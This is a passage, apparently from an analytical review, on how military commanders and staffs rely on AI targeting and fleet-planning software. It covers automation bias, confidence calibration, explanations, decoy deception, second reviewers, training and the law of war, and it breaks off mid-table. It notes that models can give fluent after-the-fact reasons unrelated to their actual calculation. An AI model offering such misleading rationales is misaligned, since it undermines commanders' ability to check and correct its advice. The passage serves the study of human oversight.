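Planning software did not choose the *Vincennes*'s position, so the case is not direct evidence of how admirals treat such software. It does show a danger that a low score for civilian safety may represent. In the example's forward position, crews would have only minutes to tell airliners from attackers, possibly while fighting someone else. A planning tool that counted only the civilians near the fleet's intended targets would leave out the airliners' passengers.

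### Evidence for and against a threat

The US Navy responded to the shootdown with a research programme, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). Its designers built a prototype display for a ship's captain and the officer who directs the ship's weapons, which they describe in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996).

The designers began by studying how such officers decide. In 87 per cent of the exchanges in which officers assessed a situation, they matched what they saw to something familiar, and in 12 per cent they built a new explanation. Under pressure, officers confused track numbers such as 7003 and 7033, recalled a climbing aircraft as descending, and kept their first view of a threat after new information had arrived. The designers therefore left the decisions to the officers and focused on making existing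 data easier to remember and compare. For example, an arrow showed whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, which the *Vincennes* crew had to work out.

One panel, the "basis for assessment", listed the evidence for and against the current view of an aircraft, what was unknown, and what the officer had to assume. For example, an officer might have to assume that an aircraft carried a weapon in order to treat it as a threat. Seeing that assumption written down could prompt the officer to send a friendly aircraft to look.

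Eight experienced teams tried an earlier version of the prototype in a simulator. Each played two scenarios with it and two without, in crowded coastal waters where many aircraft were hard to identify. With the prototype, the teams picked out significantly more of the important contacts in the early and middle parts of the scenarios, but not at the end, when those contacts may have become obvious. They were also significantly more likely to defend themselves in time against imminent threats, and spent less time asking one another for basic data. They issued about as many warnings with the prototype as without it.

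These results are encouraging, but they don't establish that listing evidence against a threat prevents another *Vincennes*. The measured gains were in noticing threats and defending against them. The paper's only support for the evidence panel reducing the danger of firing at a neutral aircraft is the officers' opinion that it would help. Morrison and colleagues could not test the panels separately, and the officers looked most often at the panels showing a quick summary of an aircraft's data, its flight path and the planned responses. The sample was also small, at eight teams.

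Later work gave a reason for caution about the panel. *Air Threat Assessment*, by Liebhaber and Feher, summarises studies in which Navy personnel with air-defence experience seemed to decide early what kind of aircraft they were facing. When data didn't fit, they showed no sign of switching to another type and kept the conflicting data within their first view. In about 36 per cent of those cases, they explained the mismatch. People who can explain away one contrary reading can probably do the same with a list of them.

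Liebhaber and Feher also describe a new program for rating threats, developed after experienced officers had judged the prototype's method too simple. Its ratings correlated at 0.708 with those of 17 experienced participants, so the two sets of ratings shared about half of their variation. Like the experts, the program rated enemy aircraft as more threatening than friendly ones. An aircraft's threat level has no true value that a researcher can look up, so agreement with experts was the available standard. But a program that copied the experts' judgement perfectly would also copy their mistakes. This problem would be worse for a tool that ranks fleet positions, because experienced admirals may disagree about the aims as well as the facts.

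The list of assumptions is the most useful idea to carry over to fleet planning. For the two positions, the list might show that the forward one ranks first only if the enemy's submarines stay north of the strait and merchant ships keep to their usual lane. A staff could gather some information about both assumptions before the fleet sailed.

### What war college officers say they trust

In October 2023, Lushenko surveyed the attitudes of senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, the people who will command fleets and armies (*AI, trust, and the war room*, 2026). In an earlier article for the Modern War Institute, *Trust but Verify*, he reported that the survey produced nearly 100 usable responses and over 800 ratings, and that the sample does not represent the Army, the Navy or the US military as a whole.

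Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI-enabled technology that US Army forces used in a large war against an equal opponent. Lushenko randomly varied nine features, including its purpose, precision and autonomy, the civilians it killed, the soldiers it saved, and who regulated it. After each description, the officers rated their trust from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust). This design, called a conjoint experiment, let Lushenko estimate how much each feature affected trust while the others varied. Lushenko reports the effects on a scale from 0 to 1, so multiplying by four converts them to points on the original scale.

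| Change in the description | Effect on stated trust, from 0 to 1 | Effect in points, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest level of civilian deaths instead of 0–2 | −0.31 | −1.24 |
| Maximum precision instead of moderate | +0.11 | +0.44 |
| Full autonomy instead of control shared with a human | −0.09 | −0.36 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 | +0.36 |
| Gathering intelligence instead of carrying out strikes | +0.07 | +0.28 |
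| High contribution to the mission instead of medium | +0.05 | +0.20 |

Officers' trust did not clearly depend on whether the technology operated on the ground, in the air or in space, or on which other countries had adopted it. They trusted manually operated technology less than technology with shared control, so they did not simply want as little automation as possible.

This table can't supply the weights for a planning tool. Officers may well care more about civilians than about the mission, but the table can't show whether they care six times as much. The civilian feature ran from almost no deaths to the highest level in the survey, while the mission feature in that row moved only from medium to high, and a wider range usually produces a larger effect. The same problem of scale let one pair of weights favour either position in the example.

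"Trust" also covers more here than confidence that a system will be right. Lushenko defines it as a decision to use a technology in the belief that it will reliably perform as expected. A highly accurate weapon could still kill many civilians if a commander used it in a city, and an officer might give it a low rating for that reason. That isn't a flaw in a study of which systems officers find acceptable, but it means the ratings can't show whether trust was calibrated.

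The officers also did not have to act. They received no recommendation to follow, check or reject, and Lushenko acknowledges that a survey cannot reproduce the sleep loss and anxiety of a crisis. He presents the 2026 results as evidence about strategic decisions, although the officers read about technology that the Army used in a war. He argues that the same attitudes probably carry over between levels of command, and suggests that scholars who disagree could repeat the survey with explicitly strategic decisions.

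Attitudes may also vary with rank. In November 2023 Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, the university programme that trains future officers. They trusted the technology more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept lower precision, particularly when the technology contributed most to the mission. If their behaviour matched their answers, a fleet staff could include junior planners who favour a tool's recommendation and a commander who doubts it.

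Direct evidence on fleet positioning is missing. The TADMUS teams had to assess approaching aircraft, and Lushenko's officers, some of whom came from the Naval War College, rated technology on land, in the air and in space. Nobody in either study had to place a ship, with or without a machine's advice. The experiments on algorithm aversion and automation bias don't fill the gap, because they used buildings and aircraft. To help fill it, researchers could give naval staffs the same situation with different recommended positions, hide a known false assumption in some of the plans, and record who found it and what they did next. This could show whether officers notice a false assumption, but not which position was best.

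### Plans that nobody can follow

Some writers think commanders will soon face plans that they can't assess at all. Hill and Blair, a professor at the US Army War College and an Army officer, argue in *Alien Oracles* (2025) that advanced AI will find strategies by searching through far more possibilities than a staff can consider, and that the more original a strategy is, the harder a commander will find it to understand. Their best-known example is the program AlphaGo's 37th move in a game of Go against the champion Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a mistake but which proved decisive.

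Asking the machine to explain its recommendation may not help, because it can produce a plausible reason afterwards that has little to do with the calculation. A commander must then either follow a plan without understanding it or reject it and risk losing to an enemy who accepts such plans. If the argument is right, an admiral who insists on reasons will tend to reject the plans that would have surprised the enemy.

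The comparison with Go is weaker than it looks because AlphaGo's designers could run huge numbers of complete games under fixed rules to find out which moves tended to win, and naval war has no such supply of games. Hill and Blair also recall General Ulysses Grant's 1863 campaign against Vicksburg, which succeeded although General William Tecumseh Sherman expected it to fail. One success doesn't show whether a plan was brilliant or lucky, and people are less likely to remember the generals whose reckless plans failed. Sherman at least knew Grant, but planning software for a major naval war would have no comparable record.

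Hill and Blair propose comparing several AI systems that different teams have developed independently. If the systems' recommendations agree, the plan goes to the commander with more confidence. If they disagree, people investigate. Hill and Blair take the idea from artillery, where crews fire only after separate calculations match.

Agreement between systems is stronger evidence the more independent they are. Suppose three systems each answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether the enemy will try to close the strait, correctly 80 per cent of the time. If their errors are unrelated and all three agree, the chance that they are right is about 98 per cent. If all three rely on the same mistaken intelligence about the enemy's submarines and always err together, the chance is still 80 per cent. The outdated record behind the strike on the school at Minab would have caused the same error in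 every system that relied on it.

Artillery also has the advantage that physics determines where a shell will land. Two good planning systems can disagree about where to position a fleet without either miscalculating, because one gives more weight to civilian ships. Investigating the disagreement would still be worthwhile, since it might reveal those weights.

Another reply is that a commander can test a machine's plan without following its reasoning. A chess player who can't say why a computer recommends a move can still look for a countermove that defeats it. A fleet's staff can first check the plan's assumptions: whether the tankers can reach the rendezvous, whether the sensors work at the stated range, and when somebody last saw the submarines. They can then change one assumption at a time and see whether the ranking changes, as it did when forward's mission score fell by 0.05. Finally,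 officers playing the enemy can try to defeat the plan.

These tests are better at exposing a bad plan than at confirming a good one. Suppose a fleet using the plan wins 14 of 20 war games, and a fleet using the staff's own plan wins 11. Chance could easily produce that gap between 70 and 55 per cent, and distinguishing the two rates reliably would take about 160 games of each plan. A human staff has no time to play 320 games. A computer could play them, but it would have to simulate the enemy, and Probasco and her co-authors warn that simulation works only as far as it represents reality. The risk is greater if the planning software developed its strategy in the same simulator, because it may have learned to exploit a flaw in the simulated enemy that real admirals don't have. The staff would then learn more from a few games against people who know the plan and want to defeat it than from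 thousands more against the simulated enemy.

The time available limits how thoroughly the staff can check a recommendation. Hill and Blair cite a simulated Taiwan crisis in which leaders slowed down to question an AI system's logic, and treat the delay as a danger. When the staff prepare a deployment over several weeks, they have time to question the logic, and the fleet can often turn back if an assumption proves false. If the ships must move by dawn, the staff may have time to vary the weights and call the tanker captain, but they can't assemble a team to play the enemy, so an original plan would reach the admiral without anyone having tried to defeat it.

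## Which displays, procedures and training bring reliance closer to accuracy

A staff with little time can check only some of the software's recommendations, so it needs to know which ones are likely to be wrong. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) sorts the proposed remedies for misplaced reliance into three groups. Some give people information, such as a confidence figure or an explanation. Others make people think harder about the advice, and others build their skill through training. None works every time, and explanations have sometimes made over-reliance worse.

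Some remedies only change how often people accept advice. Under the stricter standard in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), people rely on a system appropriately if they can tell its right advice from its wrong advice and act on the difference. Suppose software makes 100 recommendations, 80 right and 20 wrong, and officers approve 80 per cent of each group, or 64 right and 16 wrong. A more persuasive display might raise both rates to 90 per cent, giving 72 right approvals and 18 wrong. A display that helped officers spot errors might give 68 right approvals and 8 wrong.

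The persuasive display adds eight approvals of right recommendations and two of wrong ones. This reduces total harm if following a wrong recommendation does less than four times the harm of rejecting a right one. But the display hasn't made anyone better at recognising errors. It might score higher on a questionnaire about overall trust anyway, and *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), on explainable AI, notes that much research still measures trust that way.

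### Confidence figures

A confidence figure should help commanders spend their checking time on the doubtful recommendations. The figure is calibrated if, for example, about 90 of every 100 recommendations marked 90 per cent are right. The numbers below are invented to show how calibration can fail.

| Confidence on the screen | Recommendations | Right where the army tested the system | Right after the fighting moves to a city |
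|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 90 | 68 |
| 70% | 100 | 71 | 55 |
| 50% | 100 | 49 | 46 |

In the city, an officer who approves every recommendation marked 90 per cent expects 10 errors per 100 and gets 32. Recommendations with higher marks are still right more often, so the staff could use the marks to decide what to check first, but no longer to decide what to leave unchecked.

It takes many cases to detect that a confidence figure has become inaccurate. If a perfectly calibrated system gives 100 recommendations a confidence of 90 per cent, the number correct will usually vary from 84 to 96 by chance alone. Calibration also isn't enough by itself. The system described earlier, which was much more reliable in open country than in cities, would be calibrated overall if it marked every target 88 per cent, but nobody could tell from that figure which targets to check.

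Neural networks' confidence often doesn't match their accuracy, even when no enemy is interfering. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites 2017 work by Guo and colleagues, who found that high-confidence predictions were often wrong. Engineers can adjust a system's confidence scores to match its test results, but the adjustment holds only while new cases resemble those in the test.

The software's confidence scores are unlikely to stay accurate in war. Buildings, weather and camera angles change as an army advances, and CSET warns that deception and patchy sensor coverage skew the data that commanders receive. Deception is worse than new terrain because the enemy can aim it at the cases in which the software is most confident. Suppose the software gives each of 100 objects a 90 per cent chance of being a rocket launcher, and 90 of them are. If the enemy learns what earns that score and sets out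 50 decoys that also earn it, only 90 of the 150 objects are real, or 60 per cent. Engineers could correct the scores if they learned what each object had been, but a bomb may destroy the evidence.

An accurate confidence rating helps only if people use it well. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students chose between two uninhabited vehicles for each of 200 missions, with up to 25 seconds per choice. A program recommended one vehicle and was right 75 per cent of the time. About half the students also saw whether the program was "somewhat" or "highly" confident. When it was less confident, these students took longer and rejected more of its advice, both wrong and right. Overall, they were no more accurate than students who didn't see the labels.

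For example, if 60 of 100 low-confidence recommendations are right and the label makes people reject an extra tenth of both the right and the wrong ones, they avoid four errors and lose six good recommendations. This still helps if a wrong strike is more than one and a half times as bad as a missed target, but better checking would avoid the four errors without losing the six good recommendations. In a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter on advice about aircraft icing, pilots showed less automation bias when they saw the system's up-to-date confidence than when they knew only its overall reliability. But a common strategy was to reject all low-confidence advice, including advice that was right.

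### Reasons and source data

The students in the 2024 experiment used the program's advice more accurately, decided faster, reported less workload and trusted the program more when the screen showed more of how it had reached that advice. In half the missions, the screen showed only how the program had weighted travel time, fuel and the risk of discovery. In the other half, it also showed the calculation, the conditions the program had considered (such as rain) and their expected effect on each vehicle.

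The task suited explanations unusually well, because the right answer followed from numbers on the screen and a student could redo the calculation. Other experiments with similar tasks were less encouraging. Tatasciore and colleagues found that fuller displays also made people more likely to agree with the advice, so most of the benefit came from accepting right advice and little from rejecting wrong advice. Bhaskara and colleagues found that people became worse at telling right advice from wrong.

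Language models increase this danger because they write fluent reasons for almost any answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 American adults difficult factual questions, such as whether the lungs or the skin contain a higher percentage of water. Participants saw answers from a fictional model called Theta, some right and some wrong. Each answer came alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with three clickable sources, or with both the explanation and the sources. The last column below averages the results for right and wrong answers.

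| Shown with the answer | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | Correct final answers if half the advice is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people follow both right and wrong answers more often. Sources reduced how often people followed wrong answers by ten points, without reducing how often they followed right ones. People followed wrong answers so often partly because Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of a pilot group could answer, and the wrong answers seemed more plausible.

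The best display depends on how often the system is right. If 90 of 100 answers were right and people behaved as they did here, explanations alone would lead them to follow about 4.3 more right answers than sources alone, but also about 1.5 more wrong ones. Sources would then be the safer choice only if following a wrong answer were about three times as bad as rejecting a right one, which may well be the case in targeting.

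Sources raised people's confidence even when the answer was wrong, and 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. Nearly all the links led to accurate material, but a commander can't count on that. At Minab, a link to the targeting database would have led to the same error, but a recent photograph might have exposed it.

People also followed wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself (69.7 per cent of the time) than when it was consistent (83.3 per cent). Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers were contradictory. According to one, more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations it gave were 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. A tool that highlighted contradictions might therefore be useful, but if a model learned to write more consistently without becoming more accurate, people would lose one of the few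 clues they notice.

Explanations help most when they make checking the AI's answer easier than doing the task unaided. In an experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues, described in Romeo and Conti's 2025 review of 35 studies, *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, 731 people solved mazes with an AI's help. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation was easy to check. People had little reason to read an explanation that was as hard to follow as the maze.

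A single combined score tends to discourage checking. Kupfer and colleagues had 93 people choose job candidates with an AI dashboard. Those who saw one overall matching score examined the details less than those who saw separate scores for education, skills and personality, though their decisions were not significantly worse. A planning tool that shows an admiral only a total score for each fleet position could well have the same effect.

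In the Israeli targeting experiments, giving officers the source data closed the gap in approvals, but it may not have made them better at refusing unsound strikes.

### Judgement first, pauses and second reviewers

People who see a machine's answer first tend to look for evidence that supports it. Asking for their own judgement beforehand gives them something to compare the machine's answer with. Romeo and Conti cite experiments by Agudo and colleagues in which people assessed a defendant's guilt, and wrong advice from an AI harmed their judgements more when they saw it before forming a view.

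Buçinca and colleagues tested this order as one of three "cognitive forcing" designs, which make people think about a problem before they can accept an answer. Their 199 participants chose ingredient substitutes for meals. The forcing designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than ordinary explanations did, but participants found them more demanding and liked them less. People who enjoy hard thinking benefited most. The officers who most need such a step may be the first to switch it off, so an armed force would need to make it compulsory.

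Making a judgment before seeing the AI's answer can also cause problems. In Cabitza and colleagues' work with radiologists and cardiologists, some doctors held on to their first answer, and others stopped checking once the AI agreed with them.

In targeting, officers usually see the software's nomination first. To get an independent judgement, a staff could mix nominated buildings with others from the same district and have an analyst classify them all before seeing any labels. At 1,000 targets a day, the staff could do this only for a sample, but that would still show how often analysts and software disagree.

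Asking for a judgement after the advice has appeared may have the opposite effect to the one the designer intends. Humr and Canan (2024), in *Intermediate Judgments and Trust in Artificial Intelligence-Supported Decision-Making*, recruited 192 people, including 43 students at a graduate school for military officers. Each participant looked at 21 pictures in which a simulated AI had labelled and counted objects. One group had to agree or disagree with the AI, and the other only had to acknowledge its advice. Everyone then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to delegate the decision to the AI. Participants were not told that the AI's labels were right 48 per cent of the time.

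Humr and Canan counted a rating of 75 or more as a decision to delegate. After a five-second wait, the results for the group that had to choose were as follows:

- 71 per cent agreed with the AI, and 60 per cent of those delegated.
- 29 per cent disagreed, and 14 per cent of those delegated.

These add up to 46 per cent, compared with 41 per cent in the group that only acknowledged the advice. If the question had only recorded an opinion people already held, the two totals should have matched, apart from chance. Humr and Canan model the gap with quantum probability, mathematics from physics in which asking a question can help create the answer. A simpler explanation is that people who have just said "agree" want to stay consistent.

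The effect may also be very small. Averaged over seven waiting times, the delegation rate was 55.6 per cent in the group that had to choose and 53.0 per cent in the other group. That gap could be due to chance, although the group that had to choose delegated more at six of the seven times. Even so, neither the study nor the case of the targeter who clicked "accept, accept, accept" supports the hope that an "agree" button makes people more critical.

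The same experiment made participants wait between 5 and 35 seconds before submitting their rating. Among participants who only acknowledged the advice, delegation was lowest after 5 seconds, at 41 per cent. It was 62 per cent after 25 seconds and 53 per cent after 35. Longer waits did not steadily make people warier of the AI, which was wrong more often than right.

A pause gives an officer time to check, but no reason to check and no new evidence. Telling people to use the time well may not be enough either. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), participants managed uninhabited vehicles and, when their trust was inappropriate, received a message to take their time and check the display carefully. The message didn't improve their accuracy, but a fuller display of the program's reasoning did. A pause would probably work better if the officer had to complete a specific check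 during it, such as opening the newest photograph and recording its date.

A second reviewer can catch errors the first one missed, but adds little unless both work independently and as carefully as they would alone. If each reviewer finds 60 per cent of errors independently, together they find 84 per cent. If the second reviewer sees the first one's approval and overlooks the same errors, they still find only 60 per cent. If each relaxes because the other is there and finds only 40 per cent, together they find 64 per cent, barely more than one careful reviewer finds in half the staff time. The two-person crews in the flight simulator missed as much as people working alone, which suggests that this is a serious risk. Hiding the first reviewer's verdict and giving the second reviewer different evidence would reduce it.

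### Learning from the record

People can learn how a system's stated confidence relates to its accuracy, even when the confidence figures are badly wrong. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), some participants worked with an overconfident AI, others with an underconfident one, and others with an AI whose higher confidence meant *lower* accuracy. In every condition, participants became more accurate over repeated trials and better at telling right advice from wrong. In the paper's model of this learning, people adjust both their general trust in the AI and how much weight they give to changes in its confidence.

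That helps a force that can't guarantee calibrated software, but it helps less if the force seldom finds out which judgments were right. An enemy can also change how reliable high-confidence recommendations are faster than officers can learn to adjust, as the decoys would.

An officer's confidence is a poor substitute for a record of past accuracy. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), advice raised people's confidence in both themselves and the AI, but they didn't check the advice enough. In the first of its two studies, confidence was a weaker guide to accuracy among people who had asked for advice. The second study, which examined exposure to advice, found no such effect, so the harm may come from choosing to rely on the AI.

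Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, propose an indicator that marks each opinion, human or machine, as one to trust or distrust. It uses a contextual bandit, a program that learns by trial which options bring the highest reward in different circumstances. Before a decision, the program uses the facts of the case, everyone's opinion and the team's provisional choice to estimate which option will bring the highest reward. It then marks the opinions that match that option as trustworthy.

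Henrique and Santos measure how far a team falls short with

*T* = |*G* − *g*|,

where *G* is the reward the team would have earned by following the best opinion every time and *g* is what it actually earned. If each of ten decisions was worth one point and the team earned seven, *T* is three. The indicator earned 10 to 38 per cent more reward than the people in three existing sets of data.

But Henrique and Santos calculated those gains afterwards by scoring the choices that the indicator favoured, and nobody made a decision while looking at it. An officer who follows the indicator without question has only replaced one machine's advice with another's, and one who distrusts it may ignore it. The method also needs a reward to learn from, which a force might supply for identifying vehicles, but not for judging proportionality or positioning a fleet.

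### Training

Training can show officers when a system fails before lives depend on it. The US Defense Department's strategy for responsible AI, which Mezzacappa et al. (2025) summarise, includes education, training, confidence measures and user feedback among the ways to "ensure warfighter trust". Calibrated trust is a slightly different aim, because a soldier may need to learn to trust a system less. The department's Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation is named after this narrower goal.

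Explaining in advance what information a system uses can help. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) had people avoid collisions in a simplified ship simulator with an imperfect decision aid. Instructions describing which features of the situation the aid used made people comply with it more and perform better. This is one of the few experiments set at sea, though avoiding another ship is much simpler than positioning a fleet. Greater compliance helped because following the aid improved performance in this task, but the same instructions could do harm with an aid that was usually wrong.

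Trainees also need to see the AI make mistakes. Nourani and colleagues, whose work Romeo and Conti review, recommend sessions with examples of both right and wrong outputs. People who first see a system succeed tend to forgive its later errors, while early errors can cause lasting distrust. Experts were more sensitive to this order than novices. A demonstration that shows only successes, or that begins with a major failure, is therefore poor preparation.

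Warnings about errors can increase checking, as they did in Kupfer and colleagues' experiment with people choosing job candidates. Telling people they were responsible for the result had no significant effect. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, who studied 92 radiologists reading mammograms, caution that warnings may not help people with little experience of AI tools, so trainees probably need practice as well as a lecture.

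CSET recommends that operators involved in lethal operations pass an examination for their role and that units renew their certification regularly. A useful examination would mix errors with sound recommendations and count both the errors a trainee catches and the sound recommendations the trainee accepts, so that nobody could pass by rejecting everything. Regular renewal is important because training teaches people how one version of a system fails in one setting. CSET also recommends that an officer in each unit record flaws and user mistakes. These records could supply examples for the next course.

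### When a check is worth the delay

A staff with good displays and good training still can't check everything. Let *p* be the chance that a recommendation is right, *d* the chance that a check finds an error if there is one, *H* the harm from acting on an error, and *C* the cost of the delay. Acting without a check has an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*H*. A check reduces that to (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*H* but adds *C*. Checking is therefore worthwhile when

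(1 − *p*) × *d* × *H* > *C*.

This differs from the earlier threshold for following or rejecting advice, because the commander now has a third choice: to find out more.

| *p* | *d* | *H* | *C* | Harm that the check prevents, on average | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.6 | 100 | 2 | 3.0 | Yes |
| 0.98 | 0.6 | 100 | 2 | 1.2 | No |
| 0.98 | 0.6 | 200 | 2 | 2.4 | Yes |
| 0.95 | 0.3 | 100 | 2 | 1.5 | No |
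| 0.95 | 0.6 | 100 | 4 | 3.0 | No |

With the values in the first two rows, a check is worthwhile only if the recommendation is less than about 96.7 per cent likely to be right. A small error in the displayed confidence can therefore change whether staff make the check. If the screen shows 98 per cent but such recommendations are right only 90 per cent of the time, a check would prevent 6.0 units of harm, three times as much as it would cause, but staff relying on the displayed figure would skip it.

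The fourth row can mislead as well. A check that finds few errors may not be worth the delay, but the sensible response is often to improve the check. Comparing a target with the database that produced it has a *d* close to zero if the database is wrong, whereas a new photograph might have a high *d*. Checks can also make an officer reject a sound recommendation. If that happens 5 per cent of the time when the advice is right, and loses 25 units each time, it adds about 1.2 to the first row's total, which becomes 3.2, and the check is no longer worthwhile.

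### What the sum leaves out

The law of war requires a commander to take feasible steps to verify a target, even if their average benefit is small and this sum is below *C*. Delay still matters legally, because what is feasible depends partly on time and danger. If a drone is overhead and nothing is urgent, the commander should take another look at the warehouse, even at 98 per cent.

The sum also uses averages, although the duty applies to each target. If a force leaves 50 targets unchecked, each 98 per cent likely to be correct, it can expect one to be wrong, and by following the rule it accepts that error in advance. To apply the rule, somebody must measure the deaths of people in a wrongly struck building and a delay to the operation on the same scale. If a staff sets *H* low enough, following the rule will mean checking nothing.

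A sum below *C* does not justify a strike either. When a target is about to escape, *C* may be so high that the sum stays below it even if the identification is only 60 per cent certain. Under the rule, the commander would then skip the check, but must still decide whether the evidence is good enough to attack.

Proportionality fits the sum worst, because nobody has a record from which to estimate *p*. A model by Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, shows what can happen when designers turn such a judgement into numbers. They simulated an invented cyberattack on air defences in a coastal city, which might also cut off hospital communications. The AI's authority in the planning rises with the staff's trust and shared understanding of the situation, and falls with uncertainty. Its rate of change is

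0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared understanding − 0.25 × uncertainty.

At the starting values of 0.40, 0.25 and 0.35, the result is 0.18, so the AI gains authority. The AI would still gain a little if uncertainty rose to 1, because the designers gave uncertainty the smallest weight. Later in the simulation, trust collapses and the AI loses authority. The model's estimate of military advantage then turns negative, because Maathuis and Cools made the advantage depend partly on the AI's authority. In law, the advantage of disabling the air defences depends on what that would do for the operation, not on how much the staff trust their software.

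The rule for checking can still help a staff decide where to put extra effort once every target has had the verification the law requires.

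## Whether the machine should raise ethical questions at all

A recommendation can put one duty ahead of another, as the plan to move two frigates away from the merchant ships did, and checking the facts behind it won't reveal this. People who build and study military software disagree about whether the software should point out such choices.

Some developers want the machine to warn operators about ethical questions during an operation, because tired people miss things. Others want commanders to settle the limits beforehand, when they have time to think. Researchers in Australia have proposed letting software score whatever it can measure and leaving the rest to the commander. Two instructors at a US Army school fear that officers who habitually defer to machines will lose their judgement.

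### Warnings for tired operators

As an enemy vehicle moves through a city, the operator tracking it has to keep reassessing where the weapon would land, what it would do to the vehicle, and who and what is nearby. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022) describes Athena AI, an Australian tool for such situations. Its image-recognition software looks for signs of surrender or injury, protected symbols, and people who aren't fighting. When it finds one, it alerts the operator that the person or object is not a permissible target.

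The argument for such alerts is mainly about workload. Someone who has watched one vehicle for hours may overlook a white flag at the edge of the screen, and then the commander can't respond to the surrender.

A former military legal officer wrote scenarios for the project in which people had to make hard decisions on limited intelligence. Philosophers, lawyers and engineers then worked out how software might support the law in such cases, and produced a 70-page framework that the team reviews every six months. The project also contributed to a 2021 Australian defence report, likewise called *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, which was developed from a workshop with more than 100 people from 45 organisations. Its five questions for developers are who is responsible for an AI system, how people control it, why anyone should trust it, how to use it lawfully and how to record its actions.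 Developers could answer all five without including flags, so the Method supports looking for ethical risks more clearly than it supports any particular warning.

*Case Study* (Gaetjens, Devitt and Shanahan, 2022) was the first formal application of the Method. It examines an imagined deployable version of a research system with which one operator managed 17 uninhabited vehicles in a 2018 exercise. Each such vehicle usually needs about four people, so the operator did the work of about 68. This strengthens the case for flags, because any of the other 67 or so people might have noticed something the operator overlooked.

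One part of the system takes the operator through nine required steps, based on the law of armed conflict, before weapon release. Another checks mission plans against policies, which in the exercise concerned the use of airspace. Gaetjens and colleagues ask how much nuance such tools can handle, how they resolve conflicts between policies, whether operators know about those conflicts, and whether anyone can override the result. These worries are serious because a conflict between two policies may itself be the ethical decision point. If the software resolves the conflict without telling the operator, the operator can complete every step without learning that there was a choice.

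Neither study shows that flags lead to better decisions. Bornstein worked for Athena AI, and the tool had yet to be evaluated independently when he and his co-authors wrote. Gaetjens and her co-authors had three months and one full-time worker to examine a system that didn't yet exist. Flags could also lead to errors of omission. Operators who expect an alert whenever somebody surrenders may treat its absence as permission, much as the students in the flight simulator missed events that their aid didn't flag.

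### Limits settled in advance

Kate Devitt, who worked on both Australian studies, has also proposed doing much of the ethical thinking before an operation. In medicine, an advance care directive records which treatments patients want if they later become unable to decide. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) suggests an "advance control directive" for autonomous systems that people can't supervise in real time.

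To prepare a directive, a commander would work through simulations with lawyers, technical experts and experienced operators. They would slow down simulations of fast systems, such as cyber defences, to examine each decision, and speed up simulations of slow ones, such as undersea surveillance vehicles. The directive would then record the authorised missions, the legal obligations, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and who is responsible for which functions.

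Devitt argues that training can speed up habitual ethical responses but not slow, reflective reasoning. This counts against relying on flags in an emergency, because a warning that arrives two minutes before a strike reaches commanders when they are least able to think about it. One of her examples is whether an autonomous vessel that passes a stranded ship carrying Australian citizens should help them, even if this reveals its position. A naval staff could discuss that question for days before the vessel sails.

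The medical comparison also supplies the best objection. Devitt acknowledges that advance care directives often fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because illnesses change quickly and patients can't foresee the choices they will face. Wars are no easier to foresee. She replies that designers can restrict an autonomous system to functions that people have managed to plan for, and that the system, unlike a patient, won't change its mind. That consistency is useful only while the directive still suits the situation, and it becomes a liability if, for example, the stranded ship turns out to be a decoy.

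Devitt wrote about autonomous weapons, and the argument is weaker for decision-support systems because a commander can still reconsider. But limits set in advance could also shape the options that software proposes. According to Developments Today's summary, the Breaking Defense proposal "Synthesized Command & Control" would build the commander's intent into the software as constraints. Its proponents share Talbert's worry that software will have narrowed the choices before a commander sees them.

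Such constraints would narrow the choices too. Suppose an admiral decides in March that no plan may leave merchant ships unprotected. In June the software discards every plan that does so, including the only one likely to save the carrier. The admiral sees only the remaining plans and doesn't learn what the March decision ruled out. The software could report which plans the constraint excluded and what they would have achieved, but that report would itself be a warning. Constraints set in advance can therefore reduce the number of warnings but can't replace all of them.

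### Scores for what software can measure

Simulations create a similar problem on a larger scale, because a program that tests plans or autonomous weapons may generate far more situations than people could judge one at a time. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (Akay, Tolley and Abbass, 2025) proposes that the commander approve the measures of harm and benefit before the simulation, leave the scoring to the software, and choose from a few options afterward. If nobody could design an acceptable measure for an ethical principle, the commander would assess that principle separately before making the final choice.

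This would spare the commander thousands of small questions, but somebody has to decide which principles the software can measure. Akay and colleagues recognise that proportionality is hard to quantify, but they assume for the sake of argument that acceptable measures exist and include a proportionality score in their worked example.

In that example, a simulation tests an autonomous weapon in two scenarios. Scenario 1 averages 15 for force protection, which stands for the military advantage of engaging, and 4 for proportionality. Scenario 2 averages 8 and 10. The software weights each score according to how it varies across the simulated situations. A higher total means the scenario is more favourable for using the weapon.

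| How the software sets the weights | Weight on force protection | Weight on proportionality | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
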